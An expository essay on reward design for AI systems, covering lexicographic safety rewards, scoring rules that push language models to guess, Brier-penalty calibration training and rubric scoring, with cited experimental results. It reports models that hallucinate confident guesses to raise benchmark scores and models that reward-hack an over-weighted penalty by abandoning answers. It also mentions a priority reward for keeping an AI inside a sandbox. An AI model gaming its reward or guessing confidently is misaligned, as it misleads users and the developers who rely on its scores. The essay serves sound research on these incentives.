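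Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, found a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Their Safety First axiom concerns an outcome so bad that a plan with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every plan without it. If the person's preferences among safe outcomes satisfy the usual four axioms, the reward has two parts:

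- a catastrophe is worth (−1, 0)
- a safe outcome is worth (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility

The expected value of the first part is minus the probability of catastrophe. The agent minimises that probability, then uses the second part to choose among plans that tie.

For a task with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add the assumption that past events do not change how the agent ranks futures. Write (u₁, u₂) for the value of the future after a safe step with reward r. If the task continues, the value including that step is:

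(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂)

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the task stays safe. If a robot is about to earn 3 points but has a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe later, the 3 points count as 2.7.

The usual alternative is to set a limit on risk. The two methods, and an ordinary penalty, can lead to three different choices. Suppose the robot has these routes:

| Route | Minutes | Injuries per million trips |
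|---|---|---|
| Children's ward | 5 | 20 |
| Main corridor | 8 | 4 |
| Basement | 20 | 1 |

If the designer counts each injury per million trips as a tenth of a minute, the children's ward has the lowest total, at 7 minutes. If the hospital instead allows at most 5 injuries per million trips, the fastest policy takes the main corridor most of the time and cuts through the children's ward on one trip in sixteen, chosen at random, which uses up the allowance. If avoiding injuries takes strict priority over speed, the policy always takes the basement.

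The random detour is typical of limits. Under a limit, the best policy may need to act at random and may depend on where the agent starts, because limits violate independence as well as continuity. An agent with an ordinary scalar reward, by contrast, always has a best policy that takes one definite action in each state and is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that lexicographic rewards keep this property in finite environments, but their proof assumes that each part of the reward counts for less the later it arrives. The safety part of the two-part reward doesn't, since a catastrophe is as bad in an hour as it is now. To use the result there, a designer would need a further condition, such as a time limit on every task, with the clock included in the state.

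Under strict priority, the second number would rarely affect the agent's choice, because two real plans almost never have exactly the same risk. Suppose a fourth route takes three hours and causes 0.9 injuries per million trips. The agent would prefer it to the basement route, and would prefer staying in a cupboard to any route. This follows directly from the axiom, which covers every probability above zero. If the agent learns the risks from data, small errors in its estimates will decide nearly every choice.

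One remedy is to treat routes as tied if their risks are within some slack of the lowest available. With a slack of 3 injuries per million, the robot compares the basement and the main corridor on speed and takes the main corridor. But as with minimax regret, adding an option the robot never picks can change its choice. If it can also stay in the cupboard, the lowest risk is 0, the main corridor no longer qualifies, and the robot takes the basement.

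Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. One possible use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Such a first priority works best when the agent can satisfy it completely in many ways. If a thousand plans carry no risk of escape, the agent can use the second number to choose among them.

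### Why guessing pays

A language model that answers factual questions usually gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, so guessing is better rewarded than abstaining even when p is 1 per cent. Even if the verifier never makes a mistake, the reward is wrong if users would rather hear that the model doesn't know.

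In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) find the same incentive in most popular benchmarks. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, although the scores are not training rewards. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

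School exams have long had a remedy, which is to deduct marks for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if:

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing is worthwhile when the model is more than 50 per cent confident. That threshold rises to 75 per cent for a deduction of 3 points and 90 per cent for a deduction of 9. No single deduction suits every question, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can adjust.

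In one test of four leading models from late 2025, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a deduction of 1 for a wrong answer, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. But stating the deduction was not enough by itself. With deductions of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so each would have done better by never answering.

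### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward that checks both. If the model states a confidence of q, the reward is:

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

The squared term is the Brier penalty, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

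p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q equals p, so the model gets the highest reward by reporting its confidence honestly, and that reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier reward if the model claims 100% | Brier reward if it is honest |
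|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The reward is still a single number, but the agent's answer is richer because it now includes information that a user can act on. Even a 20 per cent guess earns 0.04, so the model has no incentive to abstain, but the user can ignore the guess.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from some questions. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and took the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A calibration error of 0.37 means confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average.

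| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, rewarding honest confidence lowered accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar ones, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while adding the Brier penalty cut the calibration error to roughly half its level before training. The remaining error of 21 points is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

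A model can be well calibrated and still give uninformative confidence figures. If it is right 62 per cent of the time and gives 62 per cent as its confidence in every answer, it has no calibration error, but a user can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Damani and colleagues also found that, given one right and one wrong answer at random, the Brier-trained model put higher confidence on the right one 69 per cent of the time, while the ordinary model did no better than chance. On mathematics problems, the Brier-trained model scored 67 per cent, and a separate network trained only to judge the ordinary model's answers scored 78 per cent.

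### When the penalty backfires

The balance between the two terms matters. Suppose the designer doubles the Brier penalty to emphasize calibration. An honest model now earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. In that case, the model can earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards avoid this. The reward must encourage honesty about confidence, and it must never give less for a right answer than for a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. With a Brier penalty of weight k, a right answer at zero confidence gets 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0, so k can be at most 1. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to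 score forecasts, does not meet the second requirement because it has no upper limit.

They also trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different weights. These are its accuracies on their version of HotpotQA, where they removed two paragraphs at random, and on the easier problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset:

| Weight of the Brier penalty | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
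|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave up mostly on the harder HotpotQA questions, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath it gave up on everything, although the formula does not favor giving up on problems it can solve more than half the time. On a third dataset, BigMath, accuracy hardly changed, even on problems the model usually got wrong. The incentive to cheat was the same on all three datasets, and Tan and colleagues do not know what determines whether a model discovers it.

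Some of the lost answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This looks like reward hacking if the designer wanted a best guess, and like good behaviour if the designer wanted the model to abstain when it was probably wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better, but they show that the two approaches are closely related. A Brier penalty of weight 1 is a weighted average of all the possible exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, where the model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds the exam's threshold. The model therefore has to state its confidence without knowing what the deduction will be.

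Other researchers have extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues reward a model for giving a list of answers, each with its own confidence. For example, a patient with a fever who is coughing blood might have tuberculosis (40 per cent), pneumonia (30) or bronchitis (30), and a doctor may need to know all three possibilities to decide which tests to order.

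On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, lists of three from the new method contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence score. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the single-answer model. A likely reason is that the reward counts right answers wherever they appear, so the model gains nothing by putting the best one first. On programming tasks, however, the first answer improved too, from 27 to 48 per cent correct.

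### How often do leading models guess?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures guessing on 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so a model that always abstains scores 0 per cent and one that always guesses scores 100 per cent. In autumn 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. LFM3, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8 per cent, so even a model with little factual knowledge can evidently avoid most guessing.

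Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the best net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore have answered about 12 per cent of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the 21 per cent it failed to answer correctly, was around 57 per cent.

Those guesses may have been reasonable under the net score, which rewards any answer with a better than even chance of being right. The wrong answers alone don't show whether they were, because some of the right answers were presumably guesses too. A user who needs 90 per cent certainty would want the model to abstain more often, so one net score cannot suit both that user and one who accepts even odds. The leaderboard also does not show how the companies trained their models, so it is not evidence that calibration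 rewards produced the low rates.

### Rubrics

Essays and legal memos have no single right answer, and developers increasingly grade them with rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. A rubric for a leaflet for patients on how to take a medicine might require it to give the correct dose, warn about alcohol, explain when to call a doctor, use plain words and fit on one page. Each criterion is easier to judge reliably than the leaflet's overall quality, and the developer can see from the separate judgments what went wrong.

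Most of that information is lost when the developer adds up the points. A leaflet whose only fault is a wrong dose scores 4 out of 5, the same as one whose only fault is running on to a second page. During training, the average score could rise from 3.5 to 4 while the share of leaflets with the correct dose fell from 90 to 60 per cent, because the model had learned to write short, plain leaflets. Giving the dose a larger weight would help, but the total would still be a weighted sum, so points on other criteria could still make up for a wrong dose at a fixed rate. The total also leaves out anything that isn't on the list, a weakness that appeared in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment even with a strong judge.

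Evaluators do the same thing when they combine tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the factual questions makes up 10 per cent of the overall index and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate.

Another option is to give credit only when an answer meets every criterion. An answer with a wrong dose then earns nothing, however plain its language. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents with 1,275 criteria in total, is scored this way, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2 per cent of the tasks. But all-or-nothing credit is a poor training signal. If a model meets each of ten criteria half the time, independently, it will meet all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, and the rest will earn 0 whether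 they missed one criterion or all ten.

A compromise is to add up the points but let one serious fault cancel them. Artificial Analysis does this in a test of legal work, where a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Used in a training reward with partial credit, such a veto could still reward risky writing. Suppose a cautious memo meets 80 per cent of the criteria and contains nothing invented, while a bolder one meets 90 per cent but has a one-in-ten chance of citing a case that doesn't exist. The cautious memo earns 0.80 and the bolder one earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average, so the model learns to take the risk. A two-part reward that compared memos on invented cases first would favour the cautious one.
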